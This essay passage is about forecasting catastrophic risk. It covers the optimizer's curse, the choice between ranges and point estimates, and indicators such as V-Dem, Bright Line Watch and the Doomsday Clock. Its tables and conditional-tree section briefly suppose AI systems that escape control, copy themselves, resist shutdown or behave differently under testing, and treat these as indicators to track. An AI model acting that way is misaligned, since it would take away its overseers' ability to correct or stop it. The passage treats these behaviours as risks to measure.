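### The optimizer's curse

An analyst who picks the most frightening dangers from a long list will tend to pick overestimated ones. This is an example of the optimizer's curse. The online reference entry *Optimizer's curse* illustrates it with three options, each worth exactly zero. If someone estimates each value with a random error whose standard deviation is 1, the highest of the three estimates will average about 0.85, so whoever chooses that option will usually be disappointed.

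The blogger titotal applied this idea to extinction in June 2026, in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* The post simulates an analyst who looks at 100 threats. Each has at least a one in 10 million chance of causing extinction, and threats ten times as dangerous are a tenth as common. The analyst's estimates contain random errors, and about a third are off by more than a factor of 100 in either direction. In one run, the threat that looked worst had an estimated probability of 6.64% and a true probability of 0.00002%. Over thousands of runs, the analyst overestimated the threat that looked worst by a median factor of about 60,000.

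Most of that factor comes from the assumed size of the errors. The overestimate of the top threat cannot be larger than the largest error on the list, whose typical size follows from simple statistics.

| Threats compared | Typical error in each estimate | Largest overestimate on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Factor of 100 | About 84,000 times |
| 10 | Factor of 100 | About 1,000 times |
| 100 | Factor of 10 | About 290 times |
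| 10 | Factor of 3 | About 5 times |

The last row is close to what Ord claims for his own estimates. If his margin of error is right, the curse might inflate his largest figure at most fivefold, but the figure could be nearly worthless if titotal is right about the errors.

*Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, cites a survey that asked AI experts for the chance of extinction within five years. Their answers ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10, so at least some of them must be wrong by an enormous factor. But the median of a large group should be less erratic than one person's guess, unless the whole group shares the same error.

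One reader objected that titotal's result came entirely from choosing too wide a range for the errors and too narrow a range for the true dangers. titotal tried again with smaller errors and more varied dangers, and the median overestimate was still a factor of more than 100. The same reader suggested, more tentatively, that combining many people's estimates would reduce the noise. titotal replied that existential risk researchers form a close community and may have inherited the same early mistake.

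A more basic problem is that the model almost rules out serious dangers from the start. With its main settings, there is about one chance in a thousand that any of the 100 threats has a true probability above 1%. An analyst in that world should distrust an estimate of 6.64%, because threats that probable practically don't exist there. The forecasters disagree about whether they exist in our world. titotal concedes that the assumed distribution of true risks is the weakest part of the argument, and that threats unlikely to kill everyone can still be worth preventing.

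The post is more convincing about comparisons between threats. In another simulation, half of the threats were well understood and half were speculative, with much larger errors in their risk estimates. The worst-looking speculative threat typically appeared 175 times as dangerous as the worst-looking well-understood one, but was really about a quarter as dangerous. Ord rates the existential risk from AI at 100 times that from nuclear war. His ranking may be correct, but the difference in uncertainty alone could produce a gap that size.

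The factor of 50,000 does not apply to the breakdown of democracies or to a great war. Both have happened, so the historical record limits how wrong an estimate can be. A milder correction is reasonable for the AI figure in the invented example, the largest and most speculative of the three. If selection has doubled it, the true risk is 5%, and the chance of avoiding all three hazards before any response is 87% instead of 82%.

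### A number or a range?

Estimates of the probability of catastrophe from AI alone range from near zero to near 100%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who gives 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who thinks the probability is effectively zero. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues against using such estimates to guide policy.

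Estimates of small probabilities are especially unreliable because the wording of the question can change the answer. Members of the public gave estimates of the probability of extinction that were about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when it asked for percentages. An institute employee expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, but the tournament did not test this. Karger says that researchers do not yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, so the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low.

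A range avoids some false precision, but only if the forecaster explains what it covers. "Between 78% and 95%" could describe the invented example, where the table shows that the whole spread comes from different assumptions about the response. The same range could also mean that several forecasters disagreed, or that one forecaster was unsure. More evidence about how governments behave would narrow the spread that comes from assumptions about the response, but four months of argument in the tournament did little to narrow the disagreement between forecasters.

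Even someone who prefers a range often has to reduce it to one number. A government deciding whether a precaution is worth its cost must give some weight to each end of the range, and the result depends heavily on how it averages them. The ordinary average of the sceptics' 0.1% and the concerned group's 25% is about 12.6%, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 1.6%. Samotsvety used a geometric mean to combine four forecasts of a third world war, of 10%, 10%, 12% and 40%, and got 15%, compared with an ordinary average of 18%. The ordinary average is right if each forecaster seems equally likely to be correct. A geometric mean gives less weight to a single very high figure, which may be sensible if that figure is probably a mistake.

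Karger argues for publishing numbers because policy debates about these dangers already depend on them, since everyone who proposes a law or a budget assumes that the risk is large enough to matter. A stated figure lets others explain why they think it is too high or too low. That seems right, and it is a good reason to give a central estimate along with the range. Past cases make such an estimate reasonably informative for the breakdown of an established democracy. For extinction, a tenfold difference between two figures may reflect little more than how someone asked the question, so the range should be wide and the central estimate should carry little weight.

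## Which indicators could track the risk?

An indicator is a measurable quantity whose value should change someone's estimate of the risk. Possible indicators for established democracies include expert ratings of their institutions, pandemic preparedness scores and how long governments take to act on a warning. Several of these give some information about whether a democracy is decaying or unprepared, but only the preparedness scores have been tested on a large scale in the real world, with mixed results.

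### What makes an indicator useful

A good indicator gives different readings in worlds that are heading for catastrophe and worlds that aren't. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 10%, and a certain warning sign appears in 60% of the cases that end badly and 15% of those that end well. Bayes' rule gives the risk once the sign has appeared:

(10% × 60%) / (10% × 60% + 90% × 15%) = 6% / 19.5% = 31%

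The chance of seeing the sign is 19.5%, and the chance of seeing it and then suffering the catastrophe is 6%. If the sign doesn't appear, the estimate falls to 5%. The result depends on the ratio between how often the sign appears in bad cases (60%) and in good ones (15%). A sign that appeared in 90% of both would leave the estimate at 10%, however alarming it looked.

People easily forget to ask how often a warning sign appears when no catastrophe follows. Treisman (2024), in *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety*, calls this the "warning-signs fallacy". Throat cancer often causes a persistent cough, but most people with a persistent cough don't have throat cancer. Likewise, weak conservative politicians helped Hitler into power, but weak politicians are far more common than dictators like Hitler. Treisman hypothesizes that mistakes like this make people too afraid for democracy,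 but he presents no evidence for it.

An indicator also has to change early enough for someone to act. A cancelled election is very strong evidence that a democracy has broken down, but by then voters have lost the easiest way to remove the government. Earlier signs, such as pressure on judges, leave more time but are weaker evidence, because many democracies go through them and recover.

Finally, an indicator should be hard to game. Researchers have looked for election fraud in the digits of official results, because officials who invent numbers tend to favour certain digits. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, point out that once this test is public, cheats can randomise the digits. If the sign in the example appeared in only 20% of the bad cases because rulers had learned to hide it, seeing it would raise the estimate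 from 10% to just 13%, and not seeing it would lower the estimate only to 9.5%.

Two independent signs as good as the original one would raise the estimate from 10% to 64%. If both came from the same experts reading the same newspapers, the second would add almost nothing. V-Dem, Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) all lowered their scores for American democracy for 2025, and International IDEA's *Global Democracy Report* (2026) also puts the country at 50-year lows. These organisations were judging the same events, so their ratings are not four independent pieces of evidence. They also disagree about the size of the decline. By Pew Research Center's figures, the fall on V-Dem's scale was about nine times as large as the fall on the EIU's.

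### Turning judgements into scores

V-Dem doesn't ask its experts how democratic a country is. It builds its scores in stages:

1. Experts answer narrow questions about one country in one year, such as whether an election was free and fair. Each possible answer has a written definition, and usually five to ten experts answer each question.
2. A statistical model adjusts for experts who are unusually strict or lenient, and gives less weight to those who often disagree with their colleagues about the direction of a change.
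3. The adjusted answers go into separate indices for clean elections, freedom of expression and freedom of association. V-Dem combines these with two factual measures, the share of adults who may vote and whether officials are elected, to produce an index of electoral democracy.
4. Adding measures of the courts, the legislature, civil liberties and the rule of law produces the Liberal Democracy Index.

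The formula in the third stage is the average of two others, one that adds the five parts and one that multiplies them. Multiplying prevents a country from making up for rigged elections with a free press. In a simplified version with equal weights, a country that scores 0.9 on all five parts gets 0.75. If its score for clean elections then drops to 0.1, adding gives 0.74 and multiplying gives 0.07, so the country gets the average, 0.40.

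V-Dem also reports a margin of error, which is wider where experts disagree. Nord and colleagues explain that it recalculates all past scores every year as the data improve, so scores from the 2020 and 2026 editions are not comparable. The index is also slow, since V-Dem published its scores for 2025 in March 2026, 14 months after the first events they cover.

Bright Line Watch, a group of American political scientists, produces a faster and simpler indicator. Several times a year it asks political scientists at American universities to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. It invites about 10,000 people and usually gets 500 to 1,000 responses (Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, 2024). The average ratings below come from Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026).

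| Survey | Average rating of American democracy |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 67 |
| February 2025 | 55 |
| April 2025 | 53 |
| September 2025 | 54 |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | 58 |
| February to March 2026 | 57 |
| July 2026 | 60 |

The survey showed a steep fall by February 2025, about a year before V-Dem's report. It also showed that the fall was concentrated in the first months of the year, which a single annual score cannot show. The group surveyed another 492 political scientists in October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. Bright Line Watch (2026) described the ratings as stabilising and then partly recovering.

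A rating of 60 is hard to interpret by itself, so the group also asks experts to rate other countries. They recently gave Mexico 60, Poland 63, Britain 83 and Canada 88. They gave 93 to an imaginary strong democracy and 47 to an imaginary "illiberal" one, where the opposition has less access to the media and the government influences the choice of judges. By this standard, the United States in July was closer to the illiberal democracy than to the strong one.

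The ratings seem to react to the news. American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, during a survey. Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026) reports an average of 60 before the raid and 56 after. Experts may have taken the raid, which Congress had not approved, as new evidence that nobody could restrain Trump. But they rated it a less serious threat to democracy than many other recent events, so a four-point change between two surveys shouldn't move anyone's estimate much.

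### Are the experts too gloomy?

V-Dem's model can correct for one strict expert, but it would have trouble if all the experts became stricter at once. Little and Meng argue in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* that something like this may have happened. News coverage of threats to democracy has grown, and experts who read it may now judge the same behaviour more harshly than they did twenty years ago. The world would then seem to be getting less democratic even if it wasn't.

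To test this, Little and Meng collected measures that need less judgement. Ruling parties should be losing fewer elections if they are successfully undermining democracy, but they have lost at about the same rate since the late 1990s. The winners' share of votes and seats has, if anything, declined. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders tried to evade term limits in 60 of the 234 cases where a limit would have forced them out, with no clear trend over time. None of those attempts were in a full democracy. More journalists are in jail than in 2000, but killings of journalists have fallen since about 2008. An average of 12 such measures, where higher values mean more democracy, was almost as high in 2020 as it had ever been.

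Little and Meng accept that rulers may have switched to subtler methods that these measures miss, but they think people who claim a worldwide decline should have to show this. They also think bias among experts probably explains at least part of the gap.

Knutsen and colleagues, who work on V-Dem, reply that general pessimism among the experts should have lowered scores nearly everywhere. Between 2012 and 2022, V-Dem's electoral index fell clearly in 32 countries and rose clearly in 11, while more than 100 showed no clear change. In the countries that declined, scores for freedom of expression and civil society fell more often than scores for the conduct of elections. More pessimistic experts might also be expected to lower their ratings for earlier years, which they are allowed to revise. But fewer than 1.4% of experts had revised any old ratings since 2019, and those who did were not systematically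 harsher.

The differences between countries are better evidence than the lack of revisions. An expert who has become gloomier may rate this year harshly and never think of revising the rating for 2009, so the lack of revisions doesn't show very much. But even the differences between countries don't rule out a bias that mainly affects countries in the news. Knutsen and colleagues concede that their model probably couldn't correct for a bias shared by all of a country's experts.

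Their criticism of the alternative, Little and Meng's "objective" measures, is more convincing. Many of these measures set standards so low that a damaged democracy scores the same as a healthy one. Denmark and Hungary, for example, get the same score on whether several parties may compete. Term limits can also mislead, since Rafael Correa abolished them in Ecuador to stay in power, while Erdoğan adopted them in Turkey as he was concentrating power. Objective measures also still require judgement. In one widely used election dataset, two people coding the same case agreed 83% of the time on average, and only 58% of the time on some questions.

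Bright Line Watch has looked for bias among its own respondents. In 2023 it found that political scientists willing to work as V-Dem experts gave higher ratings than those unwilling to, for all 13 countries in the survey. People who often answered its surveys were no gloomier than people who rarely did. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues admit that these comparisons can't rule out excessive gloom throughout the profession. Bright Line Watch has found some sign of it in experts' forecasts of specific bad events. They predict too many, so it now adjusts their forecasts downwards. Someone who expects too many bad events won't necessarily judge the present too harshly, but the two tendencies are probably related.

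Treisman suggests that such gloom might be common because people judge an event to be likely if they can easily imagine it, and a coup is easier to picture than another year of muddled negotiation. People also pay more attention to bad news than to good, he suggests. He recalls a French book from 1984, *How Democracies Perish*, which suggested that free government might soon vanish from the West, but the number of democracies rose by 35 over the next ten years.

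The truth about the global trend may lie between the two sides. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* estimates democracy scores from verifiable facts and finds either no change or a modest decline in the world average. Little and Meng (2024), the two critics, say in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that everyone in the debate agrees democracy is declining in at least some countries. For established democracies, that point matters more than the world average. The disputed data also stop in the early 2020s, and pessimism that built up among experts over a decade would not explain why ratings of one country fell by 14 points in five months.

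Asking about specific events can reduce the role of mood. With the forecasting site Metaculus, Bright Line Watch tracks 37 possible signs of democratic erosion in the United States in 2025 and 2026, and 11 had happened by August. One was the president pardoning at least ten of his associates. Another was a senior military leader joining an election campaign, but it counted because a recently retired vice admiral had filed to run for Congress, which few people would find alarming. Forecasters still gave this event a 7% chance months after it had happened, until two AI forecasting systems flagged that she was already a candidate.

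### Measuring preparedness

The Global Health Security Index shows the risk of trusting untested scores. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security launched it in October 2019, with research by the Economist Intelligence Unit. It used 140 questions to rate how well 195 countries could prevent, detect and respond to an outbreak. The United States ranked first with 83.5 out of 100, and Britain second with 77.9. Within a year, both had some of the highest reported COVID-19 death rates among rich countries.

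In an early study, Haider and colleagues (2020) found that countries' scores on the index did not correlate with how fast they detected the virus or how many people died. Another early study, by Abbey and colleagues (2020), found that the index did not predict how well OECD members, which are mostly rich countries, handled the pandemic.

These comparisons were somewhat unfair to well-prepared countries, which tend to have older populations and to count their dead more completely. Suppose a well-prepared country reports 200 deaths per 100,000 people and a badly prepared one reports 50. If the second country records only one death in three, its true figure is 150. If the first country's older population makes its expected death rate from the same epidemic two and a half times as high, its 200 deaths are equivalent to 80 in the second country. After both corrections, the well-prepared country's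 death rate is just over half the other's, although its official rate is four times as high.

Ledesma and colleagues (2023) made adjustments of this kind in *BMJ Global Health* and found that countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality, though the United States still had far more deaths than expected from its score. Some members of the team had helped create the index, which is a reason to want independent confirmation. A 2022 study of 177 countries in the *Lancet* also allowed for age and under-reporting, and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infections or the death rate among the infected. It did find that countries where people trusted their government and one another had fewer infections.

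The Global Health Security Index is probably a fair measure of a country's capacity to respond to an outbreak, but a poor predictor of its actual response. Its researchers relied on public documents, so a government could earn points for a plan that its officials had never practised. The United States' rank of 175th for access to health care in 2019 was an early sign of trouble. A better test would be to send laboratories and hospitals evidence of an invented outbreak without warning, and have outsiders record how long staff take to notice it and tell the government. This would be much harder to game than a questionnaire, though it couldn't show whether a president would heed the warning.

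### What the Doomsday Clock measures

The best-known indicator of global danger is the Doomsday Clock, published since 1947 by the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb. A board of experts usually sets the time once a year, based on how close they think humanity is to "midnight", a catastrophe of its own making. They consider nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and new technologies such as AI. In January 2026 they set the clock to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever.

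The Doomsday Clock does not measure probability. The artist who designed it chose the original seven minutes to midnight mostly because they looked good on the cover of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The Bulletin's board has never said what risk a minute stands for, so the change from 17 minutes in 1991 to 85 seconds today doesn't mean that the danger has grown twelvefold. The clock is also too slow to follow a crisis. It stood at seven minutes before, during and after the Cuban missile crisis. The magazine's editor, who then set the time himself, moved it back to 12 minutes in 1963, after a treaty limiting nuclear tests.

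Forecasters can't use the Doomsday Clock to update a probability with Bayes' rule, because nobody knows how often it would show 85 seconds to midnight in a world that was going to avoid catastrophe. The clock is better seen as a yearly opinion from well-informed people who want leaders to act. The statement published with it is more useful to a forecaster than the time, because it lists what the board thinks has improved or worsened.

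### Choosing questions that matter

Forecasters can look for indicators more systematically by asking which early events would most change their long-run estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute developed a method for this, called conditional trees, and tried it on the risk from AI. Experts suggest events that might happen within a few years, then estimate how likely each event is and what the risk of catastrophe by 2100 would be if it did or didn't happen. The answers form a tree in which each branch is one way the next few years could go.

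If the current estimate is *r*, the event has probability *p*, and the estimate would become *r*₁ if the event happens and *r*₀ if it doesn't, one simple measure of the question's value is the average change:

*p* × |*r*₁ − *r*| + (1 − *p*) × |*r*₀ − *r*|

The table applies this to invented questions for someone whose current estimate is 10%. The last row is the warning sign from the start of this section.

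| Question | Chance of "yes" | Risk if "yes" | Risk if "no" | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the great powers hold a summit on AI? | 50% | 9% | 11% | 1.0 points |
| Will terrorists release an engineered virus? | 1% | 60% | 9.5% | 1.0 points |
| Will an AI system escape and resist shutdown for a month? | 20% | 22% | 7% | 4.8 points |
| Will the warning sign appear? | 19.5% | 31% | 5% | 8.1 points |

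The virus attack would be dreadful news, but the question about it is no more informative on average than the one about the summit, because the answer will almost certainly be "no". A good question has an uncertain answer that would change the estimate substantially.

Real questions seem much weaker than the one in the last row. When the institute brought together people who disagreed strongly about AI, the best question they found was whether an independent evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, would conclude by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to reduce their disagreement only slightly.

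For American democracy, the 2028 presidential election looks more informative. In July, Bright Line Watch asked experts what rating they expected in 2032, depending on who wins. Their averages were 72 if a Democrat wins, 67 if a Republican without Trump's endorsement wins, and 49 if a Republican with his endorsement wins. That 23-point spread is large compared with the 14-point drop in 2025. But these are guesses by people who have been too pessimistic before, and an expected rating is not a probability of breakdown.

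Whichever question a conditional forecast uses, forecasters will learn by 2030 whether the event happened, but not whether they were right about how much it should change the estimated risk for 2100.

### Watching the response

Much of the disagreement about the default is over how well governments and firms will respond, so it makes sense to measure their response directly. One measure is the delay between a credible warning and an enforced rule. Thirteen years passed between scientists' warning about the ozone layer and the Montreal agreement. In Europe, more than five years passed between the Commission's proposal on AI and its power to fine the makers of the most capable models. The European delay was shorter, but AI may also leave much less time to respond.

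The choice of start and end dates can change the measured delay. The AI Act became law in August 2024, so a government that counted from proposal to law would report a delay of a little over three years, not five. Researchers should therefore choose the warnings in advance and measure the delay up to the point when a regulator first makes someone change what they do. Otherwise a government could improve its record by quickly passing laws that it never enforces.

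Spending on prevention is easier to count but also easier to fake, because a ministry can relabel an existing hospital budget as "pandemic preparedness". A rise in spending may mean that the government is taking more care, or that it is responding to a greater danger. If spending doubles while the danger grows fourfold, spending relative to the danger has halved. The most informative figure may be what a government spends five years after the last disaster, when voters have stopped thinking about it.

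Reports of near misses are the hardest indicator to interpret. Suppose AI companies have 20 serious accidents in one year and report half of them. The next year they have 16 and report three quarters. Reports rise from 10 to 12 even though there are fewer accidents. Punishing companies for every report would quickly reduce the number of reports but leave everyone less safe. Aviation addressed this problem by protecting people who report. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to send confidential reports of their mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and a prompt report usually spares them a penalty for an unintentional violation.

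Another useful indicator for AI would be the share of serious accidents that companies disclose before an outsider discovers them. A fall in reports probably means fewer accidents if that share is high, but it may only mean that outsiders weren't looking if they usually discover most of the accidents.

### Eight indicators to follow

The table lists eight indicators, with rough judgements of their lead times. The indicators concern different outcomes, so a fall in V-Dem's index should raise an estimate of democratic breakdown much more than an estimate of human extinction. Forecasters should write down in advance which readings would change their minds, because almost any result can seem to confirm what they already believed.

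Estimates should also move in small steps. No one has shown that any early indicator here is four times as common in bad cases as in good ones, as the sign in the first example was. A ratio between 1.5 and 2 seems a more cautious guess, and would raise an estimate of 10% to between 14 and 18%. The behaviour of defeated rulers deserves a much higher ratio, but that evidence comes very late.

| Indicator | What it tracks | Lead time | Main flaw | Raise the estimate if | Lower the estimate if |
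|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index | Decline towards breakdown | Years, less a reporting delay of up to 14 months | Experts may share the same mood | Several established democracies fall by more than the margin of error | Scores recover and stay up for several years |
| Bright Line Watch's expert rating | Decline of American democracy | Months to years | Reacts to the news and covers mainly one country | It stays below 50 for a year | It returns to the upper 60s and stays there |
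| What rulers do after losing elections | Whether voters can still remove them | Almost none | Comes very late | A defeated ruler refuses to go and the ruling party agrees | Losers leave promptly even after close results |
| Global Health Security Index, checked by surprise exercises | Ability to contain a pandemic | Years | Governments may not use the capacity they have | Officials repeatedly miss the invented outbreak | They catch it quickly under governments of different parties |
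| Tests of whether AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | Loss of control over AI | Months to a few years | A system may behave differently in a test | Independent evaluators find that it can | More capable systems keep failing, even when evaluators help them try |
| Delay between a warning and an enforced rule | Speed of correction | Years | People dispute when the clock should start | The delay is longer than the time available | The delay shrinks while the danger grows no faster |
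| Spending on prevention | Effort before a disaster | Five to ten years | Ministries can relabel old spending | It falls soon after each disaster | It stays high when no disaster is in the news |
| Reports of near misses | Weak safeguards | Months to years | More reports may only mean more honesty | Severe cases increase, or outsiders discover most of them | Severe cases decrease while minor reports keep coming |
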